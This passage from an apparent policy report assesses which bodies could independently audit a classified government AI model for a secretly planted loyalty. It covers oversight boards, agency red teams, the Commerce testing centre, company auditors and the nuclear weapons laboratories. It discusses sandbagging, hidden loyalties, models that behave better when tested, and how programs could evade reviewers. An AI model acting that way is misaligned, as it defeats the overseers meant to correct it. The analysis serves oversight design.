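The case matters for a technical board mainly because the privacy board's statute has no clause protecting members from removal. Congress had once provided that members served at the president's pleasure, and it dropped that wording in 2007. The appeals panel did not consider the deletion a clear enough sign that Congress wanted to protect them. If Congress wants members to have protection, it has to write it into the law. The court could also avoid the constitutional question by deciding that Congress never protected these members.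 It would then not have to decide whether Congress could protect the members of an advisory board, and a future AI reviewer still wouldn't know whether it could be protected.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board a better model than the Interim Committee. Congress created the board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, many of which do classified work. It has its own engineers and keeps resident inspectors at the main sites. They work beside the people they inspect but report to the board.

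When the board makes a formal recommendation, the energy secretary must answer publicly, normally within 45 days. If he rejects all or part of it, the board can repeat the recommendation, and he must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress. He must produce a plan for carrying out whatever he accepts. When the board believes a threat is immediate or severe, the president makes the decision instead, and even then the board cannot close a building itself.

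This arrangement has often worked. In 1994 the board warned that plutonium and other materials left over from Cold War weapons production were stored in unsafe forms and containers. The department accepted the recommendation and spent years stabilising the materials. In 2009 the board warned that a fire after an earthquake at the plutonium building in Los Alamos could expose the public to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose of radiation. The secretary accepted that recommendation too, and the laboratory removed flammable material and strengthened parts of the building.

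These successes involved problems that a secretary also wanted to fix, such as the risk of a plutonium fire. In 2019, the board asked for more protection against accidents at a tritium plant in South Carolina. The secretary rejected the recommendation and said that work already under way was enough. He may have been right, but the board could only repeat its recommendation. A similar board might get an accidental fault in an AI model fixed, but not a loyalty that the program's leaders had ordered.

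#### The 2018 order

The board's statute entitled it to ready access to facilities, people and information. In May 2018 the Energy Department interpreted that right narrowly in Order 140.1, which told its employees and contractors how to deal with the board. The department defined the public whose safety concerned the board as people outside a site's boundary, which excluded the workers inside. The order also exempted the less hazardous nuclear facilities and let officials withhold drafts and other papers written before a decision.

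A classified AI program could copy each of these moves. It could claim that a reviewer's job was to protect the public from released models, so models used only inside the program were outside the reviewer's authority. It could exempt smaller models, including those that generate training text for the largest ones. And it could call a safety case a draft until it wanted approval.

The board objected that the order conflicted with its statute. Congress sided with the board and in December 2019 changed the law to require "prompt and unfettered access" and to make clear that workers' safety was included. The department replaced the order in 2020. The board had spent more than a year and a half arguing for access, which is longer than many AI models remain useful.

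#### One member left

The stronger wording hasn't ended the disputes. In the summer of 2026, the board's chair wrote to Congress about the nuclear site in Nevada, complaining that the board couldn't get unredacted reports from top officials, operational databases or schedules of highly hazardous activities (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). Inspectors can't watch dangerous work if they don't know when it will happen. A reviewer of AI models would have the same problem if the program kept its schedule of training runs secret.

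nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) reports that four of the board's five seats were vacant by August 2026. Without a quorum, the board can't issue the formal recommendations that the secretary must answer. The article comes from a campaigning website and asks readers to contact their representatives, but it blames administrations of both parties for failing to fill the seats. It also reports that the department has restricted the board and its inspectors at Los Alamos while the laboratory increases production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons.

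The nuclear board is weak partly because a weapons plant keeps running by default while the board waits for a document or a new member. The binding votes Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would reverse that default, and they might secure access better than stronger wording in the statute would. But they would also make the members easier to dismiss under *Slaughter*.

### Finding five members and a staff

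The board would need people who can audit a frontier model and are legally allowed to see it. There seems to be no public count of them, but a rough estimate suggests there are few. A 2019 government count found well over a million people eligible for access to Top Secret information, a little under 1% of the American workforce. If 1,000 people in the country could competently search a frontier model for a hidden loyalty, and they held such clearances at the same rate as everyone else, fewer than ten would be eligible. That would be enough to fill the board's seats but not to staff it.

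The guess of 1,000 could easily be several times too high or too low. Some skilled people already work for defence contractors or intelligence agencies, which would raise the overlap. But the government generally gives clearances only to citizens, and many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. The practical answer is to choose people for their skill and then clear them, as the privacy board did with Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. Clearing someone can take many months, so Congress would have to start well before the first model was ready.

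The department that runs the program should not decide who gets cleared. The nuclear board's staff need clearances from the Energy Department, which they inspect. Another agency could do the background checks for a technical board, but it too would answer to the president.

Being good at AI research isn't enough either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. She wants to assess candidates on their understanding of such risks, and suggests looking for them at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and the Pentagon's testing organisations. She notes that many or even most of the AI companies' staff might already be working for the project.

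In the same survey, people who knew the concepts were also more worried about the risks, so a board chosen by her test of expertise would probably be more cautious than the profession as a whole. A president could call it stacked, and he might have a point, but a board of people who had never thought about the problem would be worse. Congress could also appoint members who know how to test weapons or investigate fraud. They may have no fixed opinion about AGI, and they have experience with contractors who hide things.

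#### Conflicts of interest

Most qualified people have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to work for one later. If the government built its model from one company's technology, a board member with shares in that company might gain from a quick approval, and one with shares in a rival from a refusal. Independent groups have ties too. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both commissioned METR to evaluate their models. Ties to the program could matter even more, because a member who expected to run part of it after her term would hesitate to make enemies there.

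Part-time service makes recruitment easier but brings in more outside interests. LeBlanc and Felten served part-time, and they told Judge Walton that they weren't owed back pay because their other work paid more than the board did. A secret model probably needs full-time members, with pay closer to what companies offer. Even then, the government may struggle to keep them. Civil service cuts have already reduced oversight of nuclear material security, and the agency responsible has lost more staff than it had recently gained, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026).

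A member with a conflict of interest usually sits out the decision, but this works badly when the board needs a supermajority. If a board of five needs four votes and two members sit out because they own AI shares, the remaining three can't approve a model, so a sound one could stay switched off. Members should have to sell their AI shares before they start, and they should be barred from working for the program or its suppliers for a few years after they leave. Substitutes vetted in advance could also replace a member with a conflict, as long as the president couldn't choose which one.

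#### Depending on the program

A board can keep its legal independence and still come to rely on the program for its technical knowledge. The best methods for training and inspecting a secret model may also be secret. Members who joined with up-to-date knowledge would fall behind within a year or two unless the program's engineers taught them. The board might then borrow the program's test tools, hire its former staff and ask its researchers whether an odd result mattered. Each step would be reasonable, but together they would leave the board relying on the program's judgement to check the program's work. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a milder form of this problem with Admiral Rickover.

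The board could keep its skills current by doing its own research. For example, some of its staff could plant loyalties in smaller models, and others could try to find the loyalties without being told which models were altered. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute learned from a similar exercise how unreliable their methods were. The board would learn from these exercises how often it missed a real loyalty and how often it flagged a model that had none. It should report both rates with any refusal so that a president or judge can tell how strong the finding is.

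### How a board does on the three tests

A board could get very good access, but neither of the real boards shows that a statutory right to it is enough. Congress would have to name the weights, training records and logs in the statute, and forbid approval while any request for them was outstanding. The board would also need enough staff and computing power to use what it got.

An independent technical board could have more power in practice to block decisions than any congressional committee. Five full-time members can handle a dozen major decisions a year, and Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints would let them refuse a training run before it started. Their power would still depend on a law that makes unapproved deployment illegal.

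The idea's greatest weakness is that a president could probably dismiss the members of a binding board at once. Members of an advisory board might have a better legal claim to protection, but Felten's term ran out before the courts had decided his claim. The risk of removal matters less if the board is meant to catch the program's director, because a president would normally want to know if his director had built a model loyal to someone else. If the board is meant to catch the president himself, a fixed voting threshold would mainly delay him until the Senate confirmed replacements for the members he had fired.

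## Could other agencies' red teams do it?

A technical board would need a new law, new members and months of clearance checks. Federal agencies already have cleared staff and secure computers, and in 2026 several of them were testing frontier models. If the Pentagon ran a national model, a red team from another department could start attacking it within weeks, but only if the president wanted it to, because he directs all of these agencies. That year the White House silenced the main civilian testing office without changing any law.

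### The testing system of 2026

President Trump ordered the current system on June 2, 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks, 60 days to build it. They were to write classified benchmarks, which are standard tasks that measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and design a voluntary framework for companies to let the government try a model early.

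The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials such as the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. A company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

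The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. But the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials went through it with staff from the big technology companies on August 4. Three people familiar with it then said it would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The White House had still not published it by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

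De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, complains that nobody outside knows when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. She wants the model released by default once time expires. That seems right for a company's product, because officials could otherwise suppress it by doing nothing. But officials want to deploy the government's own model, so the same reasoning supports withholding it by default when time expires.

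The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider can catch his mistakes. The federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the departments that sponsor them, so if the Pentagon were the developer, a centre that relied on Pentagon contracts would have the conflict of interest that the proposal is meant to avoid.

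### What the testers may see

The order doesn't use the word "weights". Companies are to provide "access", subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, which could mean anything from a chat window to the complete model file. Older agreements were just as vague. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, "access to major new models" before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported the May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These permit testing in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), but that doesn't help much if the testers can only send prompts.

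The testers may have better access than anyone has made public. The only clear case in which they could have downloaded a model's weights is DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that NIST describes as open-weight and that its testing centre evaluated in April 2026. No public document entitles them to download the weights of an American model.

Access is a bigger problem than time. Twenty testers working eight-hour days would put in 3,520 hours in a month of 22 working days, almost 15 times what the British testers had for their five small models. But extra hours add little if the testers can only ask the model questions. Lamerton and Roger's black-box techniques never exposed the planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom it served.

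The benchmarks also measure the wrong thing, because they test how well a model can break into computers, and a model with a secret loyalty might be no better at that than any other. A model that deliberately did badly could score below the threshold and avoid the review. To guard against this, the testers would need the right to train copies of the model, which is how the British team recovered the hidden abilities of its sandbagging models.

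Keeping the benchmarks classified does help, because a company can't train its model to pass tests it has never seen. That protection might not apply to a national program. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the developers of a program in the same department could be colleagues of the people who wrote the questions.

### Models the system doesn't reach

The framework covers companies' models, mainly those they plan to release. In *Under the Radar*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, calls this a loophole. Companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months while preparing them for customers. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model four months before fully releasing it. The institute estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones.

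A classified national model would stay in this loophole permanently, because nobody would ever release it. The institute's remedy, which would suit such a model well, is for companies to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that equals or beats their own best on the classified benchmarks. Under that rule, a program couldn't avoid review by calling its model unfinished, and reviewers would hear about the model before it had done much work on its successor. But the institute wants the disclosures to go to the NSA, the Treasury and similar offices, so for a government model, one part of the executive branch would be informing another.

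A separate presidential memorandum of June 5 comes closer to covering the state's own AI. The Congressional Research Service quotes its requirement that systems adopted by national security agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate lawfully. The memorandum makes the agencies themselves responsible for ensuring this. A model secretly loyal to the president could easily meet the first four requirements, since he would be able to steer it.

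The government's power to stop companies wouldn't help either. The June export controls barred Anthropic from providing its strongest models to foreigners. A model that stayed inside the American government and had only American users would automatically comply with such controls.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, was the government's main tester of frontier models until 2026. The Biden administration set it up under another name, without an act of Congress. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Commerce Department took down the section of its website describing CAISI's three new testing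 agreements, without explanation.

On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies implemented the new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources linked the instruction to fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The centre could still run tests and share its results inside the government. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the newspaper that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

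The fear is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model helped to attack a power station could be useful to an attacker. But officials could have removed the dangerous details and published the rest. De Mooy suggests publishing each year how many models were reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, none of which would help an attacker. A reviewer of a national model could publish the same figures, and a sudden drop in completed reviews would at least alert Congress.

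Members of both parties objected. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary for the specific justification. He also pointed out that the centre and its British counterpart had published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. An administration that can choose which reports appear can publish those about a rival's models and withhold those about its own.

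By then the centre had lost another director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST took over temporarily. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre.

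The Associated Press reported on November 8, citing two former officials, that officials had asked staff at the US centre for AI safety to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the full story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions, but sent a statement about Trump's new AI task force and a report on risks that he had commissioned. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still had no permanent director. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If each tester cost $400,000 in pay, overheads and computing, that budget would cover 25 people.

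Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. They may be right about companies' models, because a president is more likely to act on a warning from people he sees every week. With a national model, though, the testers might need to investigate the White House itself, and they would be reporting their suspicions to it.

None of this required amending a statute or winning a court case. The centre's critics worry that someone will alter or mute its findings. There is no public evidence that anyone has, but the centre no longer publishes most of its work, so outsiders would have trouble telling.

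### The Pentagon's test director

Congress has created a more independent tester inside the executive branch. It established the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The services still run the tests, but the director must approve the plan for each major weapon beforehand, and the manufacturer's employees generally can't take part.

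The director works in the Pentagon and reports directly to the defence secretary, so no official in between can edit the findings. Congress gets the reports too. A major weapon can't move from limited to full-rate production until the defence committees have received the director's report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. The law also gives the director access to all the department's records the director considers necessary. That wording would be very valuable to a reviewer of a secret model, because she would judge what she needed to know, rather than the people running the program.

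But the law requires only a report, and the secretary can approve full production even if the report is bad. The rule also doesn't restrict limited production, which can grow large. Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, after years of delay in finishing the tests.

A program could do the same with a model by calling each use a trial. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a limited deployment could reach every office in the government without any increase in production. The report would therefore have to come before first internal use. Congress would also need to name the model in the law, because the Pentagon doesn't treat programs run under its special rules for software as major programs, however expensive they are. The director also has no authority over a model that the Energy Department or the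 CIA runs.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office had reportedly just decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. Even if his reasons were purely financial, the cut shows that a secretary can halve a testing office without changing its legal duties.

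A smaller office could have delayed weapons, since full production still has to wait for its reports. The risk of delay would give a secretary some reason to keep enough testers. But he can also get reports on time by letting them become less thorough, with fewer people at the tests and less checking of the services' claims. An AI law could set a minimum staff and budget for the review office and bar approval while the office was below them.

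The president can also dismiss the director. He must tell both Houses of Congress why, but he doesn't have to give advance notice. Even a legal duty to give notice may not keep an official in the job, as the inspectors general found.

### Rival agencies under one president

Departments compete for money and influence, and each has reasons to expose another's mistakes. If the Pentagon ran the model, a red team at the Treasury or the Energy Department wouldn't depend on the program's director for promotion. Several teams could also catch what one missed. Suppose each of three teams had a 40% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, roughly the rate at which AuditBench's automated agent found planted behaviours. If their chances were independent, at least one would find it with probability

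$$1-(1-0.4)^3 \approx 78\%$$

This figure would be lower if the teams used the same methods, because they would tend to miss the same loyalty. The president could also suppress all three findings at once. If he had an even chance of doing so, the probability that a true warning got out would fall to 39%, and a hundred more teams couldn't raise it above 50%.

Rivalry between agencies has exposed mistakes before. Before the Iraq war, the CIA believed that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The national intelligence estimate of October 2002 recorded their dissent. President George W. Bush nevertheless cited the tubes in his State of the Union address in January 2003, and American forces invaded in March. Investigators later concluded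 that the tubes had been for rockets. Although the dissenters were correct and had the necessary clearances, the president was free to prefer the CIA's view.

The testing dispute of 2026 was also partly a contest between agencies. Some officials thought the June order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary, and the *Journal* called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The president settled the contest by signing the order, and competition between departments can't easily check a president who decides which of them wins.

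CISA is also too weak to be a good rival. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that it has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. That leaves the NSA as the strongest of the three agencies that set up the classified tests. But the NSA would be an obvious user of a national model that was good at hacking, and might run it. The NSA's director also has no protection against dismissal. Trump fired General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, about 14 months into the job, without giving a public reason.

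The case for rival red teams is much stronger when the suspect is the program's director or a foreign spy. The president would then want the truth, and a team from another department could report it to him without going through the program. The team would need to have access before the suspicion arose, because a director with something to hide would oppose granting it afterwards.

### The companies' outside auditors

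The White House has also turned to auditors from outside the government. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates. Each is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for its technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then. But no date is set for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

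The accord wouldn't cover a national model, because only companies signed it. If one of the six built the model under contract, its auditor might examine how the company manages safety in general. But the auditor could see the classified model only with clearances and a need to know, and the government would decide both. If the government took over a company, the new managers could drop the old managers' voluntary promise.

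A program could hire its own auditor, but it would be choosing and paying the firm that judged it. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but laws and professional penalties restrain them. The White House task force that agreed on the dates with the companies would be a poor substitute for such rules. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. He works for the president and would probably have a say in any intelligence agency's use of the model.

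The accord could still help indirectly. With six large companies looking for auditors at the same time, more people should learn how to inspect a frontier model, which very few can do now. Congress could start clearing some of them before a national program exists. They would have their own conflicts of interest, since the companies they audit might supply the program.

### How the agencies score

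| Tester | Access | Power to stop a national model | Protection from the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and its partners | Companies' models for up to 30 days, with no known right to the weights | None | None |
| Commerce Department's centre | Whatever companies agree to give | None | None |
| Pentagon test director | Any Defense Department record the director considers necessary | Can delay full production of major weapons, but perhaps not software | The president must tell Congress why he dismissed the director, but needn't give notice |
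| Companies' auditors | Unknown, and none to a government model | None | No role in a government program |

Red teams could do very well on access. They already have cleared people and secure computers, which Congress lacks and a new board would have to acquire. If a statute used the test director's wording and added the weights, training records and a right to train copies, red teams could begin a serious audit sooner than any of the other bodies considered so far. Without such a statute, they would see only what the program chose to show them.

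Other agencies' red teams have almost no power to block a national model. Congress could probably do no more than require that deployment wait until its committees have received the red team's unaltered report. If Congress gave a red team a veto, the president could order the head of its agency to lift the veto, and dismiss the head for refusing.

Other agencies' red teams are weakest on protection from the president. He can replace an agency's leaders, and his appointees can cut its testers or stop their reports, as they did in 2025 and 2026. A red team in another department is a reasonable defence against a disloyal program director, but if the president ordered that the model be made loyal to him, the team's findings would go up a chain of command that ends with him.

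## Could the national laboratories do it?

A president can fire the head of any agency whose testers displease him, but most scientists at the national laboratories don't work for the government. The Energy Department owns 17 laboratories and pays contractors, mostly universities and groups of companies, to run all but one. For example, UChicago Argonne manages Argonne National Laboratory under a five-year contract that took effect on October 1, 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*).

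Three of the laboratories work mainly on nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore design the part that explodes, and Sandia engineers most of the rest. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside the Energy Department, oversees all three. Many of the laboratories' staff are already cleared for nuclear secrets, and the laboratories have checked one another's classified work for decades.

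### Secure computers and company models

In 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that all three weapons laboratories share. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August of that year Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. A classified network is cut off from the internet, so the weights had to be on the laboratory's side. The model is old now, but the arrangement shows that a leading company will trust a weapons laboratory with its weights. However, the stated purpose was to speed up national security research, and having the weights does not by itself give the laboratory permission to study them. According to its account of the original agreement, the laboratory had already worked with OpenAI on safety and on evaluating the reasoning of an earlier model, o1.

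The laboratories have kept adding secure computing. In June 2026, NNSA opened a classified cloud with Amazon for nuclear weapons data (NNSA, 2026). In July, it announced two more Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. NNSA did not indicate that either was for inspecting AI models.

A slide in *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPS, or 4 × 10²¹ low-precision calculations a second. If a reviewer got 1% of that and used it at 10% efficiency, she could screen 12 million training documents of 1,000 tokens each in about ten minutes, assuming the screening model needed 200 billion calculations per token. Fine-tuning a frontier model would take far more computation, and many of those machines do unclassified science. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that Darío Gil, the department's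 under secretary for science, has said the laboratories' present capacity is insufficient for their own AI plans. A reviewer without reserved machines would have to compete with those plans for computing time.

The laboratories also test companies' models for nuclear risks. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a page on national security, says that the NNSA leads the government's evaluations of these risks in frontier models. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* reports that the agency has also worked with Anthropic on a tool to flag conversations that seek dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone else could do this work, since a tester without access to weapons secrets can't tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is right. But like the classified hacking benchmarks, these tests don't check for a secret loyalty, so the laboratories would need to recruit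 or train people who can test for one.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department is also building AI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). It had 297 projects by the end of its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13, on subjects such as fusion and nuclear fuel (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026). Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office has diverted other research money to it.

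Most of these projects apply AI to science, which is very different from building a secret frontier model, but two efforts come closer. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes a group with experts from all 17 laboratories that adapts American companies' reasoning models for the department and the NNSA. The group also writes the models' safety tests. In December 2025, the NNSA asked companies and universities for ideas about classified AI development, seeking partners to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering" (NNSA, 2025).

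The agency that oversees the weapons laboratories evidently wants secret models of its own, though a request for ideas is not a program, and a model for physics might be harmless outside physics. The department is also developing a model called Genesis-Science-1 with a company called Arcee. When it announced the model in August 2026, it said it would publish the weights (Department of Energy, 2026). Outsiders will be able to examine that model without permission.

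This work would help the laboratories as reviewers in one respect, because people who have trained a large model know which records ought to exist and where someone could hide a change. But it would make them worse reviewers of any model that they or their funder had helped to build.

### How the laboratories check nuclear weapons

Until 1992 the United States could find out whether a warhead worked by exploding one underground. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) calls such a test, in some sense, the ultimate peer review of a design. After the government stopped testing, the laboratories had to rely much more on experts who checked the calculations, including experts from the rival laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore have competed since the 1950s, each with its own designs and simulation software. A Livermore physicist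 can therefore understand a Los Alamos warhead without having any pride in its design.

Congress made an annual assessment compulsory. The law was 50 U.S.C. 2525 until December 2025, when Congress moved its provisions to 10 U.S.C. 6117. PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* reproduces the current text, which works like this:

1. Each laboratory director assesses every type of weapon for which the laboratory is responsible. The general or admiral who commands the nuclear forces makes a separate assessment.
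2. The NNSA may set up a "dual validation team" from the design laboratory that doesn't have the lead on a warhead. The team gets all the data from inspections and past nuclear tests, and does its own calculations and experiments.
3. Each director must also use a red team with experts from both of the other laboratories. It challenges the director's assessment and any dual validation, then gives him its findings.
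4. By December 1 the director reports to the energy secretary and to a council of senior officials. He must say whether any problem requires a nuclear test, summarise what the red team found and identify anything that prevented him from making an accurate assessment.
5. By February 1 the energy and defence secretaries send the reports to the president "without change". They may attach comments.
6. By March 15 the president forwards everything to Congress. If he doesn't, the directors and the commander must brief the defence committees themselves by March 30.

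The last step is clever because a president can't keep a bad report from Congress by doing nothing. Under a separate provision of the U.S. Code, when a laboratory head reports a serious difficulty with a weapon, the NNSA's administrator has ten days to send the report to the president and the defence committees. That deadline would suit an AI program much better than the yearly cycle, because a program could train another model in the 104 days between the cycle's December and March deadlines.

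The promise of an unaltered report covers only what the director writes. The red team reports to the director, who only has to include "a concise summary" of its findings and recommendations, so a timid director could soften a sharp warning before that protection applies. An AI version should send the red team's full report to Congress alongside the director's and make dual validation compulsory.

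### What the assessments have caught

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the laboratories' reviewers find faults. The law requires the submissions to Congress to be in classified form only, and officials have publicly concluded, year after year, that the country doesn't need to resume nuclear testing. That could mean the weapons have been sound or that the reviewers have missed something, and nobody can be certain which without a test. *FY2007 LLNL PER*, an official evaluation of Livermore's performance, credits the laboratory with completing a red team review, finishing its annual assessment work on time and within budget, and presenting its briefings very well. Those grades are little evidence of how good the red team was at finding faults.

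The weapons complex found its best-known recent flaw by testing parts. In 2019 the NNSA told Congress that some cheap commercial capacitors might not last for the planned lifetimes of two modernised weapons. Replacing them delayed both weapons by about a year and a half. So the complex can admit to an expensive mistake, at least when no one planned it in secret.

The National Academies found that Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a peer review, whom to include or how to deal with its findings, except for the reviews in the annual assessment and major refurbishments. The designers were also out of practice, as the two laboratories hadn't held a full design competition since 1992. Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* (2015) relays the recommendation that they start competing again, up to the point of building prototypes. Reviewers of AI models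 would also get out of practice if they only read other people's work. They could practise on small models with planted loyalties, as suggested earlier for a technical board, without building anything the government would deploy.

### Two laboratories and one AI model

If the Pentagon trained a national model, Los Alamos and Livermore could each receive the weights and the full training records and run separate audits. Neither would see the other's results until both had put their conclusions in writing. They would then exchange results and look for flaws in each other's work. Sandia, whose engineers developed the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, could check the chips and the signed checkpoints.

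This copies the best feature of dual validation, which is that the second team gets the raw data and makes its own measurements. An AI model is in some ways easier to check than a warhead, because reviewers can run it millions of times, while physicists can't explode even one warhead to check their calculations. But a model, unlike a warhead, might detect that it is being tested and behave better. The weapons laboratories also have a well-tested theory and the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and nobody has anything comparable for secret loyalties.

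How much the second and third laboratories would add depends on whether they made different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of finding a particular loyalty, a little below the success rate of the auditor that used Anthropic's tool without training data. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.1)^3 = 27.1\%$$

If all three use the same methods, their combined detection rate stays close to 10%. If they behaved like a single reviewer on half of all loyalties and independently on the other half, they would catch about 19%.

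Even full independence doesn't make up for weak methods. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding a given problem, it would take 22 independent reviewers to reach a 90% chance that at least one finds it, and the country has fewer than 22 weapons laboratories. One reviewer with a 40% chance, through better access or better tools, would be more useful than three at 10%.

False alarms add up in the same way. If each laboratory also wrongly flags 10% of honest models, 27% of them will draw a false alarm from at least one of the three. Requiring two laboratories to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower the chance of catching a real loyalty to 2.8%. A single laboratory's warning should therefore start a deeper investigation, in which the other two try to reproduce the finding, but it shouldn't by itself determine whether the model may run.

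The three weapons laboratories are less independent of one another than their history suggests. They share Venado and the OpenAI model on it, and their AI experts sit on the same Genesis team, which is building a common library of models and tools. If Los Alamos and Livermore used the same AI assistant to read their transcripts, both would miss whatever it missed. Congress could require them to use assistants from different companies and measure how often they catch the same problems. If each laboratory caught 20 of the same 200 deliberately altered models, they would have about two catches in common if their reviews were independent. If they had 18 in common, the second laboratory would be adding very little.

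### Money, contracts and jobs

Every weapons laboratory depends on the Energy Department for most of its money. The department also grades the contractors that run the laboratories, and the grades affect their fees. If the department were building the model, a laboratory that refused to approve it would be blocking a priority of its main customer. The NNSA's emphasis on production is another problem. *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’* (Salem, 2026) reports that the agency's administrator, Brandon Williams, describes it as "a production organization" and thinks that scientific work after the Cold War came at the expense of production. He was talking about warheads, but an agency focused on producing quickly is a poor sponsor for a reviewer who may need to delay a project.

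The department can change contractors too. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from the Second World War until 2006, when a new consortium took over after a series of security and management failures. Another replaced it in 2018. Most of the scientists stayed through both changes, so changing the contractor is a slow and clumsy way to get rid of an awkward reviewer. But the threat of losing the contract may be enough to discourage awkward reviews. Williams told Salem that rebidding the contract for plutonium pits at Savannah River was among his hardest decisions, and other contractors will have noticed the rebid.

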